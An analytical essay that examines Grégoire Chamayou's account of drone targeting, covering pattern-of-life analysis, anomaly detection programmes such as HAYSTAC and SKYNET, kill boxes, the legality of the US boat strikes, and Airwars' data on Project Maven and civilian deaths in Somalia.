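Hägerstrand wanted paths because he disliked how statistics represent people. He complained in 1970 that a census or a table of salary groups treats the population as made up of "dividuals" instead of individuals. According to Chamayou, he took the distinction from the painter Paul Klee. For Klee, an individual form, such as a line drawing of a body in motion, becomes unrecognisable if it loses a part. A dividual form, such as the pattern of a tapestry, repeats itself, so it can be cut in two and remain the same pattern. A salary group is dividual because half of its members still make up the same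 salary group, whereas a woman's path through the day can't be divided in this way.

Twenty years later the philosopher Gilles Deleuze used the same word, "dividual", for a change in the opposite direction. In the disciplinary societies that Michel Foucault had described, prisons and other closed institutions handled each person as one numbered member of a mass. Deleuze saw "societies of control" taking their place, in which people move in the open and codes and passwords determine what they can reach. Power is then exercised over dividual entries in a databank, and no longer over whole persons.

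Targeting, in Chamayou's view, fits neither description. He illustrates it with a third drawing by Klee, in which a wavy, repeating thread fills a figure and also forms its outline. Software first searches many tracks for stretches that recur, such as a regular journey between the same two places. Analysts can then describe one phone or vehicle by its own combination of these common stretches, and with enough of them the combination may be unique. Chamayou calls the result "a patterned individuality", because the description leads to one person even though every element of it comes from statistics about a crowd. Like discipline, the procedure singles people out and looks for signatures, but like control, it works in open space and on databases. Its purpose, unlike theirs, is to find the person, whether or not anyone ever trains him or regulates his access to anything.

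The third category is open to dispute. In *Arcana Mathematica Imperii*, Pasquinelli discusses CompStat, the statistical crime-mapping system that grew out of a New York policeman's charts. He thinks Deleuze would have recognised in it the "modulation of flows" that marks a society of control. That seems right for CompStat, because such maps direct officers to streets where crimes cluster and the officers need not be looking for a particular person. A strike, however, requires the position of one person at one moment, which justifies Chamayou's extra category.

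Chamayou is less convincing when he suggests that "we are entering targeted societies" because policing, military reconnaissance and marketing now share these procedures. His own examples show that similar procedures can involve different relations between the watcher and the watched. A shop that follows its customers through cameras and phone signals rearranges its space to attract their attention, and he insists that this differs from an employer giving a worker orders. Mistakes in marketing also do less harm than mistaken strikes, since an advertiser who picks out the wrong person has only wasted an advertisement.

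Gregory, who had discussed the subject with Chamayou at a workshop in Irvine, responded in Geographical Imaginations' *A short history of schematic bodies*. He welcomed the third figure but cautioned that violence aimed at individuals is "one (and only one)" form of present-day war. He added that the cross-hairs touch a "digital-statistical trace", not a body of flesh. He also cited the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument that a new scientific classification can create a new kind of person, and that the people classified interact with it. Gregory called the signature strike the deadliest version of this interaction. Hacking's idea applies more easily to the survivors, because only they can respond to being classified. People who learn that gatherings attract missiles may stop gathering, which makes the analysts' template out of date.

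### From signatures to anomalies

At the end of the essay, Chamayou notes that intelligence specialists admit a difficulty. They had hoped to model the signatures of terrorist lives, but hostile people look and act "much the same way" as harmless ones. Writers on ABI now present it as a way around this problem, a method for things "that don't have signatures in any single sensor phenomenology". Chamayou reads this as a move away from signatures altogether, but the phrase excludes only signatures in a single type of sensor data. A car that looks ordinary on video and a phone that looks ordinary on the network might still have a signature when combined, and someone who fuses the two sources would be looking for it.

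His argument about the "unknown unknown" is stronger. An unknown known is a person whose name the analysts do not have but whose behaviour fits a type they know, like the target of a signature strike. For an unknown unknown, they have neither a name nor a known type, so they cannot write a template for him. The proposed solution is to learn what is typical and then look at whatever does not fit. *Activity-Based Intelligence* describes the task as "discerning abnormal and/or significant activities from normal patterns of activities", which nearly equates the unusual with the important.

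Chamayou gives the example of a 2010 study in which computer scientists modelled how people carrying meal trays walk through a canteen. Suppose 1,000 people come in one day, and 990 of them go from the door to the counter, the till and then a table. The other ten do something else. One is a cleaner, and another has come back for a coat. If the operator sets the system to flag the rarest 1 per cent of paths, it flags these ten. It would flag ten people even if everyone were harmless, and it would miss a poisoner who queued, paid and sat down like everybody else. If most diners began using the back door, the system would in time treat that route as normal without anyone having decided to allow it.

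Chamayou calls this "normativity without norm". The system divides people into normal and other, but "normal" here means only "frequent". Nobody has laid down how people ought to walk, and nobody wants to correct those classed as other. The Gilbreths, by contrast, had a right path in mind and wanted workers to follow it.

Chamayou objects to treating the infrequent as a threat. He draws on Georges Canguilhem, the French historian of medicine, who distinguished anomaly from pathology. Aradau and Blanke (2022) explain in *Algorithmic Reason* that "anomaly" comes from the Greek for uneven, as of rough ground, and not from *nomos*, the law. An anomalous organ need not be diseased and may even work better than the usual kind. A departure from routine can likewise be an error or an experiment, "a fault or an adventure" in the terms Chamayou takes from Canguilhem, and we cannot tell which from its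 frequency. A system that responds to every departure with an alert does so without establishing which it is. As Chamayou puts it, "targets being unknown, it is the unknown that becomes targeted". He ends by calling the potential target *une dérive*, a drift. Debord recommended drifting as a way out of routine, but here it triggers an alert.

But "without norm" goes a little too far. Someone chooses whose movements count as the baseline, which features to record and how rare a path must be before it triggers an alarm. In the canteen, leaving kitchen staff out of the training data would make every cook an anomaly. These choices determine in advance who will stand out, even though they don't prescribe how to live.

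In *Governing others*, Aradau and Blanke (2017), a political scientist and a specialist in social informatics, take the idea further. They argue that anomaly detection produces a new figure of the "other", who is neither an enemy nor an abnormal person whom the state compares with a social norm. In their later book, they use this argument against Chamayou, who had written in *A Theory of the Drone* of a change from political adversaries to "criminals to be apprehended or eliminated". They reply that an anomaly is not yet a criminal either. They also show how slight the deviation can be. Careful conspirators try to look ordinary, so specialists tell analysts to search for small changes to a normal pattern. One sign is a closed loop, in which a few people phone one another often and hardly anyone else, as conspirators do and a close family might too.

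### Match and mismatch

Signature strikes and anomaly detection can give opposite results for the same event, because a strike requires a match with a pattern and anomaly detection requires a mismatch. The Datta Khel jirga matched what American officials expected of a militant gathering. A detector that had learned how men in North Waziristan settle disputes might not have flagged it. In the essay, the mismatch is with what a population does, whereas the alarm in the book responds to a departure from a person's own habits.

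| What analysts compare a person with | What draws attention | A harmless person it may catch |
|---|---|---|
| Known militants (signature strike) | A match | An elder at an armed gathering |
| The person's own past (the book) | A mismatch | A student who changes piano teacher |
| Everyone else (the essay) | A mismatch | A nurse who works nights |

The nurse is regular by her own standards, and the student's new route may be one that hundreds of other people take. UDRC's *Context-driven Behaviour Monitoring & Anomaly Detection*, from a British defence research project, judges movements against a person's own habits. A route someone has taken only once counts as an anomaly of place and time, and a habitual route taken at two in the morning as an anomaly of time alone. The project's dataset contained 127 of the first kind and 24 of the second. Doing this for everyone at once is much harder.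 According to *BeSTAD* (2025), which proposes a new detector, finding people who deviate from their own history in data on large populations "remains a significant challenge". The alarm Chamayou described in 2013 is therefore plausible when a drone is watching one man, but much less plausible for a whole city.

### Evidence of use

Chamayou's essay documents an ambition for anomaly detection, but none of its illustrations shows a detector choosing someone to kill. Engineers at Lockheed Martin tested their ABI software on taxi trips in an American city. The canteen example was a research exercise. The picture closest to a war shows a neighbourhood near Al Mahmudiyah in Iraq. Chamayou introduces it as pedestrian routes watched by a drone, but according to the caption, the walking paths were simulated.

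Official sources from the same period suggest that reliable anomaly detection was still far off. After a gunman attacked the Fort Hood army base in Texas in 2009, DARPA called for work on the problem. According to Aradau and Blanke, it calculated that one year of data on the base's 65,000 personnel would form a network of 4.68 billion links, or 72,000 for each person. No established technique could find anomalies in so much data "at acceptable false positive rates".

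Thirteen years after ABI began, American intelligence still lacked a good model of ordinary movement. In *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced HAYSTAC, a programme run by its research arm, IARPA, to model normal movement around the world and raise alerts when "concerning anomalies emerge". IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* explains that existing models could follow the spread of a disease or a migration but not the finer detail that analysts needed. That would require establishing what is normal at each time of day and week of the year, and for different types of people.

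In the four-year programme, one team inserts particular activities into a simulated population, and the others try to find them. IARPA wants the systems to identify 80 per cent of the anomalous activity, and also to generate movements so ordinary that only 10 per cent are detectable. An anomaly in these trials is whatever a rival team has inserted, so a high score would show that a machine can find what is odd, but not that it can tell whether the oddity is harmful, which is the distinction Canguilhem draws. The second goal could also aid evasion, because a system that can generate unremarkable movements could teach someone to make them. In a fact sheet from June 2026, IARPA (2026) still writes that the teams "will" create the simulations.

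In one of his more polemical remarks, Chamayou finds it ironic that societies which hold sacred the freedom to follow one's own way of life treat an unusual life as suspicious. HAYSTAC's stated rationale supports him. IARPA writes that its model of the normal "separates anomalous movement from that which maintains an expectation of privacy". On a natural reading, this means that people can expect privacy as long as they move like others.

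SKYNET, an NSA program revealed in Edward Snowden's documents, is the best candidate for an anomaly detector linked to killing. It analysed mobile-phone metadata from Pakistan and singled out Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The NSA's slides list him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also as an employee of Al Jazeera. Aradau and Blanke treat the case as anomaly detection, since Zaidan stood out from the wider network. But the slides are titled "Courier Detection" and describe "looking for different people using phones in similar ways". The program drew on the behaviour of earlier targets, so it was at least partly searching for a match, and a reporter who travels to meet militants may well resemble their couriers.

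Zaidan and another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued the US government in 2017, claiming that it had put them on its kill list. The government answered that it also deals with suspected terrorists by non-lethal means, such as sanctions and no-fly lists. The judge let Kareem's claim go forward at that stage, because he was a US citizen with a right to due process and described five narrow escapes from strikes in Syria. She dismissed Zaidan's claim, finding that he had "failed to allege adequately a link between SKYNET and the Kill List".

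## The kill box and the claim to strike anywhere

Patterns, contacts and anomalies may help an attacker decide whom to kill, but they don't establish where the attacker has a right to kill. Chamayou discusses that question in the sixth chapter of his book, an extract of which the magazine Utne printed as *The Kill Box* (2015). He thinks "hunting ground" describes the whole world under the war on terror more accurately than "battlefield", the term people often used.

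### Combat and hunting

In Chamayou's account, combat breaks out where opposing forces meet, so one can mark it on a map, whereas a hunt takes place wherever the prey goes. Once a state hunts its enemies, a place becomes violent because a hunted person is there, and that person carries around a "little mobile zone of hostility".

A fugitive can hide behind a border as well as in a forest, so the hunting state claims a right to pursue its prey across borders. Chamayou compares this with an old rule of English common law that let people chase badgers and foxes onto another man's land, because killing them supposedly benefited the public. Other states keep their full sovereignty only if they join the hunt. If they can't ("failed" states) or won't ("rogue" states), the hunter feels free to enter. A state with drones can watch and strike the territory from the air without occupying it, as a conqueror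 would have to.

The New Inquiry's reviewer accuses Chamayou of promising a theory of the drone and delivering "a theory of the noble soldier". The reviewer objects that states have always killed from afar, from colonial massacres to the bombing of Dresden, and that soldiers on the ground do not reliably hold back either. In 2012 Robert Bales, an American soldier, murdered Afghan civilians in person. The criticism fits the parts of the book in which Chamayou mourns the loss of reciprocity between fighters and dwells on a soldier who declines to shoot a naked enemy. It also shows that his idea of "combat" is simplified, since much of modern war was never a meeting of forces. But his contrast between combat and hunting concerns where violence may happen, and it would hold even if no soldier had ever fought fairly. The reviewer comes close to accepting this contrast, writing that the drone's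 target seems to carve out "a body-sized exception to state sovereignty".

### A box that opens and closes

The kill box is Chamayou's main evidence that the US military already had a tool suited to hunting. It is a temporary three-dimensional block of space that a commander opens, activates, freezes and then closes. While it is active, aircraft may attack targets on the surface "without further coordination with the establishing commander". For example, a commander might activate a box over a valley at noon, freeze it at two o'clock while friendly troops cross, and close it at four.

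In 2005 the president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US military, recommended kill boxes for counterinsurgency in a memo to the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. He stressed that they could be sized for open country or for a city and opened or closed quickly. Chamayou argues that if a box can be as small as one likes and last only as long as an attack, it need not be confined to a declared war zone. Attackers could open one anywhere in the world once they had located a legitimate target there. He imagines insect-sized drones that fly through a window and kill a single person, so that "your room or study could become a war zone".

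Chamayou calls the kill box "a temporary autonomous zone of slaughter" in which aircraft may fire at will. This goes beyond the doctrine he quotes, which frees pilots from coordinating each attack with the commander but does not make everyone in the box a target. He himself writes that each square of the military map has its own rules of engagement. A pilot who sees a truck in an active box still needs a reason, based on a signature or a name, to think that it belongs to the enemy.

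Derek Gregory raises two further doubts in Geographical Imaginations. Chamayou dates the kill box to the early 1990s, when the US armed forces wrote it into joint doctrine, but the US Air Force was already drawing "target boxes" around An Loc in Vietnam in 1972. A system called the Joint Fires Area has also since replaced the kill box, or at least supplemented it. Commanders using it decide in advance which cells of a standard grid are open to attack and when, and they can divide each cell into quadrants and still smaller "keypads". Neither point weakens Chamayou's argument much, and the subdivided grid even fits it.

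Gregory's more serious objection is that neither he nor, he assumes, Chamayou knows how far agencies other than the military use these procedures outside established war zones. Gregory does mention two or three boxes over North and South Waziristan where Predator drones could hunt. Because these covered whole stretches of territory and Pakistan tacitly accepted them, they look more like an ordinary war zone than like a cube around one man. The room-sized kill box is a thought experiment about where the idea leads, and Chamayou has no documented case of one.

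### Does precision give a right to strike?

Chamayou draws two principles from the kill box. The principle of precision shrinks the war zone until it is no larger than the enemy's body. The principle of globalisation requires that the attackers be able to follow that body wherever it goes, which turns the whole world into a hunting ground. Paradoxically, officials use precision to justify globalisation. In Chamayou's paraphrase, the military and the CIA claim that they may strike wherever they choose, even outside any war zone, because they can aim so accurately.

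Chamayou is right to reject this inference. A police marksman who never misses has no more right to shoot a suspect than one who often misses. Precision matters to people near a target and can help an otherwise lawful attack meet the rule against excessive harm to civilians, but it cannot provide the legal basis for the attack. If the attackers rely on the law of war, there has to be a war, and the target has to fall within its scope.

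Lawyers disagree about how far that reach extends. Mary Ellen O'Connell, whom Chamayou quotes with approval, argues that war is limited to particular places. She considers missiles and bombs battlefield weapons, which a state may use only in an actual armed conflict, and this requires intense fighting between organised armed groups. She found no such fighting in Pakistan and therefore considered the American strikes there illegal. Chamayou cites Kenneth Anderson and Michael Lewis, among others, in the debate over the opposing view, which defines the battlefield by where the participants are, so that the conflict zone "goes where they go".

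The best reason for letting a war extend to wherever its participants go is that fighters could otherwise attack, cross into a country whose police cannot arrest them, and prepare the next attack in safety. Chamayou dismisses this argument as pragmatic rather than legal. That is a fair description, but a rule that let one side retreat to safety after each attack would be hard to maintain, and O'Connell's side needs to answer that objection.

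The best reason for tying war to a place is that war has no other obvious limit. In 2010 Human Rights Watch asked President Obama whether his "global battlefield" would allow the United States to kill a suspect in a Paris apartment or an Iowa bus station. A defender of the target-centred view could reply that other rules, such as respect for a functioning state's sovereignty, would rule out a strike in Paris. But those rules protect the French state, so a suspect in a weaker state would have less protection.

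Signature strikes make the target-centred view harder to defend. The view's rule applies to participants in an armed conflict, and when the target is a known commander, the attackers may have established his role long before they fire. When they fire on strangers, they must infer from the same observed pattern both that these people are participants and that the war has therefore reached the place where they are. If the inference is wrong, the war had not reached that place, and by the rule's own terms the attackers killed these people outside it. One could therefore accept the rule for named leaders and still reject it for unidentified people far from any fighting.

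### The boat strikes

Since September 2025 the United States has used the law of war to justify killing people in waters where no war was under way. On 2 September its forces destroyed a speedboat carrying eleven people in the Caribbean. Two survived and clung to the wreck for about 45 minutes before a second strike killed them. *US military kills two in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, puts the death toll from attacks in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific at 248 or more by 5 December 2026. *US Kills Two More in Caribbean Boat Strike* (2026), from StoptheDrugWar.org, a group that campaigns against the strikes, gives the official total as 251, including 23 survivors who were never recovered and are presumed dead.

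The attackers often do not know who is on board. In The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn't Know Who Exactly It's Killing*, Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, describes a closed briefing she attended in October 2025. She said Pentagon officials told her that they "do not need to positively identify individuals on the vessels". They only had to show a connection to a "designated terrorist organization", meaning a group on a secret list, or to one of its affiliates.

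In *Killing Spree*, a report for the human rights group Washington Office on Latin America, Isacson and Walsh collect what journalists and members of Congress have learned about the criteria. The military's orders reportedly require "reasonable certainty" that the adult males on board belong to a listed group or are affiliated with one. The Obama administration's standard for drone strikes was "near certainty". Officials classed one of the eleven people in the first boat as a member and the other ten as affiliates. Jacobs understood that an affiliate could be up to "three hops away" from a member. At that distance, the NSA's contact chains could include hundreds of thousands of phones. In June 2026, two senators disclosed that the three criteria for a strike did not include having drugs or weapons on board.

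Several journalists have compared these attacks to signature strikes. The *New York Times* did so in November 2025, according to torre.news' *Trump's 'drug boat' attacks mirror controversial Obama-era tactic*, and *Spies and narcos* calls the attacks "redolent" of them. It quotes a former senior CIA official who describes the evidence against the boats as "very circumstantial". Officials reject the label. According to Jacobs, they told lawmakers that a boat strike is "not just about pattern of life", though she added that the officials did not know every person on board.

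The denial is weak, because the attackers in Pakistan also combined patterns of life with intercepted calls and other intelligence. A strike is a signature strike when the attackers infer a stranger's status from such signs, and according to the lawmakers, this happens with many of the boats. The comparison with Lavender is much looser, because no public evidence so far shows an algorithm choosing the boats.

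Coast Guard searches give a rough indication of how often such intelligence is wrong. The head of the US Coast Guard told a senator that, over thirteen months in 2024 and 2025, about one in five of the vessels his service had stopped on suspicion of smuggling towards the United States had no contraband on board. The error rate for the strikes could be lower if the military attacks only when its evidence is unusually good, or higher if it is easier to allege that a vessel is affiliated with a listed group than that it is carrying drugs. Mistakes are also harder to discover after a strike than after a boarding, because a missile destroys most of the evidence. The military paused the strikes in late June 2026, partly to evaluate its procedures. According to the inspector general's report that StoptheDrugWar.org cites, it resumed them in August with revised guidance meant to improve the identification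 of vessels associated with listed groups.

The government's legal case rests on a secret Justice Department opinion, dated three days after the first attack and known mainly from leaks. It reportedly treats the United States as being in an armed conflict with 24 Latin American groups. Turse (2026) explains in *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* that the government's argument then treats drugs as lawful military targets because their sale funds the groups in this conflict. Under this reasoning, the people on board count as enemy casualties or collateral damage. A spokesman for Southern Command, which runs the operation, told Turse that every target met the legal criteria.

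Human Rights Watch (2026) replies that no armed conflict exists between the United States and any drug-trafficking organisation, so nobody on the boats is a legitimate military target. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation to Investigate the Boat Strikes* agrees, and adds that even in a real war neither the drugs nor the people on board would be lawful targets. The critics have the better case, since an armed conflict with a non-state group requires sustained fighting, and traffickers have avoided fighting American forces because it would ruin their business.

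Even the target-centred view of war does not cover these attacks. Its defenders wanted states to be able to attack participants in an existing war across borders, but here the government first had to declare that a war existed. Their argument about sanctuaries does not apply either, because the Coast Guard can reach the boats. Two former officers count more than a thousand vessels that American forces stopped without deliberately killing anyone. Secretary of State Marco Rubio says that interdiction "doesn't work" because cartels plan for losing 2 per cent of their cargo, and that blowing up the boats will stop them. His argument is about deterrence, and one could make the same argument about drug dealers in any city.

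Chamayou was right that officials would apply the law of war in places without a war. But the government's reported reasoning relies on the word "terrorist" and a theory about drug money, not on precision, which he thought would provide the excuse. Senator Adam Schiff, a former prosecutor, said the opinion "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world".

### Project Maven and the promise of precision

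Airwars has tried to assess whether new technology makes strikes in Somalia more precise. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that combines data from drones, satellites and other sources. It uses computer vision, software trained to find objects in images, to pick out possible targets. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 because of protests, and the software company Palantir took over.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published jointly with The Intercept, begins with a case from Syria. In October 2019, three farm workers were driving through the village of Barisha while American special forces raided the nearby compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected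 his claim.

As far as anyone knows, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Anyone can check such a detection by looking at the picture, but the picture can't confirm the further inference that the people inside are hostile. Chamayou criticizes that kind of inference, and at Barisha a person apparently made it. His criticism would apply directly to pattern-of-life analysis, which Maven's designers also wanted it to perform, but Shabibi's account of this attack mentions only detection.

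Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book about the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, which Shabibi draws on. Airwars compared its records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The deaths per strike in the last row can be calculated from the other figures.

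| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The rates are also fragile, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes.

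Other things changed in these years. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted Obama-era restrictions on strikes. Lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve attacks, and the military made more use of private contractors. Nine months of the "before" period already fell under the new designation, so the comparison cannot cleanly isolate the effect of either the new rules or Maven. No one outside the government knows which strikes used the software. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed.

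The study therefore does not show that Maven caused any of the deaths. It does give some reason to doubt the promise of precision, because if the software made strikes much safer for civilians, the other changes must have increased the danger by even more. To show that this happened, advocates would need data on individual strikes, which only the military has.

The published investigation includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir told the investigators that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". US Africa Command, which carries out the strikes in Somalia, had earlier disputed outside findings about the same period. When Amnesty International reported civilian deaths from several attacks in late 2017, an official called its conclusions "incorrect", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*.

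Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 5 civilian deaths that the US military has confirmed since 2007, while Airwars itself estimates 91 to 167. Its estimate leaves out reports it considers weak, which may be why the lower end is below the 104 deaths in the four years of the Maven study. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, notes that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so researchers have no official figures for the current campaign to compare with local reports.
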